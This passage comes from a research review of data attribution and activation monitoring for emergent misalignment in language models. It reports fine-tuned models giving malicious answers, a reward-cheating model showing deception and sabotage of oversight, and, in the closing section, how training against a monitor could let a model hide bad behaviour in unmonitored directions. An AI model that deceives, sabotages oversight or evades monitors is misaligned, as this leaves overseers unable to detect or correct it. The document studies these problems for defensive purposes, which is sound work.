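Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, had more success with attention heads because they started from a known function instead of searching the whole record. They choose a head and a score f that measures how well it does its job, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token. They then use an influence function to estimate how each training example affects that score:

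influence of z on the head = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradients and the Hessian H cover only the head's own weights, which makes the calculation much smaller. This version has a minus sign because it estimates a rise in f, whereas the earlier formula estimated a fall in a loss. EK-FAC approximates the inverse of H.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period in which the heads form, then repeated that period of training, ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring examples (at most 10% of the data) in some runs and adding extra copies of them in others. Ignoring their gradients delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form faster. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had little effect.

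The high-scoring examples affect how fast the heads form, but Chen and colleagues' other results don't support their stronger claim that the examples are necessary and sufficient for the heads to form. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the changes, and induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples. Lee and colleagues saw a similar effect on speed when they gave induction tokens extra weight at chosen times. Many of Chen and colleagues' top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or the same few characters repeated, as one would expect of data that teaches a model to copy.

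In-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the prompt, improved or worsened along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in other ways, so changing the data doesn't isolate the heads' contribution.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

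To find the cause inside the model, these OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the same directions from the activations of misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

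The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They propose that the model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. In their main comparison, the rise in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

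The feature also became more active with small amounts of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the model became measurably misaligned at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. They see this as a possible early warning. However, each mixture produced a separate model, so the results don't show how the feature changes during a single run. The rise at 5% may also have been a false alarm, since the model with 5% bad data may never misbehave. A more convincing case is a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, in which the feature was also more active. That model scored zero on the main test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on others.

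Emergent misalignment can still be fixed after it appears. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. They also call their study a relatively easy case, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it and compared models before and after a short fine-tuning.

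Neither a feature's decoder norm nor a rise in its activity shows how much the feature affects the output. In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) turned to attribution scores for the features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, without using an SAE. They looked for the neurons behind emergent misalignment and planted backdoors this way, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Neurons keep the same indices throughout training and need no fitting, which would make it easier to follow them across many checkpoints.

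### Monitoring seven traits during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether changes in activations can reveal emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they ran the original model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1.

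Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations to get h. The change in each trait since the start is then

Δs = (h at this checkpoint − h at the start) · d

This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers. They trained it on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous.

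| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change in activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The prediction method mattered too, since a linear model using the same seven traits missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

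The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The researchers averaged the change in activations before passing it through the SAE, which had learned from individual activations. An average change may be very different from anything the SAE was trained to decompose. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the features and used a very large SAE.

The monitor wrongly flagged five safe checkpoints, all from runs that later became dangerous. It flagged none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those were an easy test because they all used the same dataset of number sequences, which changed the models relatively little. For a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, the harmless answers moved the trait scores 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. Across all four models, the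 monitor wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

It gave very little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main use is therefore to indicate when to run a slower behavioural test. It also doesn't identify the training examples responsible, so a developer would still need an influence method to find them.

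The monitor's reliability depends heavily on the conditions it was calibrated under. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of the small matrices that LoRA adds. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it missed every dangerous checkpoint, but recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned at the start.

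### Debugging and choosing data

Besides supporting safety monitoring, attribution during training can help explain when abilities appear, as in the work on induction heads, or how a model's use of its prompt changes, as in the Olmo-3 study. It can also help developers find the source of a fault. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had done this with Olmo 3.

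Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but had also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one didn't. Its researchers could then change those pairs and check whether the model complied with fewer harmful requests while keeping its other improvements. Their method also predicts changes in behaviour before a full training run. It predicted that Olmo would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and training did have that effect. A list of known problems would probably not have included this, which is a good reason to start from the data instead.

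Following attribution during training helps with choosing data because the most useful examples change as a model learns. Deng and colleagues' selection method, for example, looks a few steps ahead. Chen and colleagues instead used their results to create data. They had a language model describe the patterns in the highest-scoring examples and write code to generate more text of the same kind. Synthetic data based on the smallest Pythia model sped up the formation of induction heads in the larger ones as well.

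### Cost and access

Storing a full record of training is not feasible for large models. The researchers who stored 882 gigabytes for their toy model estimated that the same record for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 490 exabytes before compression, more than 500 million times as much. Chen and colleagues did not have enough compute to score the whole training set, even though the largest of their four Pythia models had only 160 million parameters. They analyzed only the period in which the heads form, which requires knowing that period in advance. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they computed influence scores but did not retrain to check them.

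The usual way to limit computation is to take a quick measurement often and a slower one rarely. The trait monitor needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint, so a developer could run it throughout fine-tuning and compute training-data influence only around a sudden change. Most of the work is then in calibration, which took 12 labelled fine-tuning runs per model, with behavioural tests at 13 checkpoints in each run. This makes sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times, but much less sense for a single pretraining run. It also helps only with changes that the quick measurement can detect.

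Most of the pretraining studies here use Pythia or Olmo because their checkpoints and data are public. Leon Bergen of Goodfire says that because Olmo's pipeline is fully reproducible, the team did not have to guess which part of it caused an effect. Ai2, which develops Olmo, has an interest in presenting its openness this way, but the experiments would have been impossible without the individual preference pairs. Results from these models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones, which differ in size, data and training methods.

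Outside researchers can sometimes work inside a company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure on-site environment. This could ease the access problem, although assessing how well a model is monitored does not necessarily require its training data or early checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI can study their own training runs, so the scarcity of public checkpoints is a stronger objection to outside verification than to the method itself.

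### Whether acting on an attribution works

A developer who finds the data behind a behaviour will want to change that data, but attribution scores do not always predict the effect. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to find high-influence examples, but deleting or doubling them had inconsistent effects. Chen and colleagues also used EK-FAC and made similar changes, which worked well. One possible reason is that copying is a simple pattern shared by a great many examples, so the scores can be wrong about individual examples and still select a useful group. Knowing when to decline an unanswerable question may depend on the data less uniformly.

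Attribution is easier to defend as a way to decide what to test. Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 candidate features before choosing ten, rather than relying on their ranking. Goodfire also tested its changes to the data. Better attribution scores could shorten the list of candidates. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. A developer can check a short list of features in a few hours or days, but properly checking pretraining data means retraining, which brings back the problem of cost.

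### Training against the monitor

A monitor may stop working once training rewards the model for passing it. Suppose a developer adds a penalty to the loss whenever the seven trait scores change in a dangerous way. The model could avoid the penalty by behaving better, or it could keep the bad behaviour and represent it in directions the monitor doesn't read. The monitor reads only seven directions, while the activations in these models have at least 3,584 dimensions, so many other directions are available. Researchers have the same worry about written reasoning, which could become less informative if training rewards or penalizes its content.

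Leaving the monitor out of the loss avoids the most direct pressure to evade it, but not all of it. A developer might keep adjusting the data and retraining until the alarm stops. Suppose none of the adjustments solves the problem, but each has an independent 2% chance of stopping the alarm anyway. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts stops it is 33%, and the developer would then release a version that still has the problem.

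Nghiem and colleagues propose using their monitor only to trigger behavioural evaluation, so a lack of alerts would not by itself prove that a fix had worked. Correcting the training data instead of penalising the activations also helps, because the gradient then has no term for the monitor's reading. A developer could keep a second monitor, built from different prompts or layers, and use it only once, at the end. These measures don't protect against a model that recognises evaluations or hides its behaviour for other reasons, cases that Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work.
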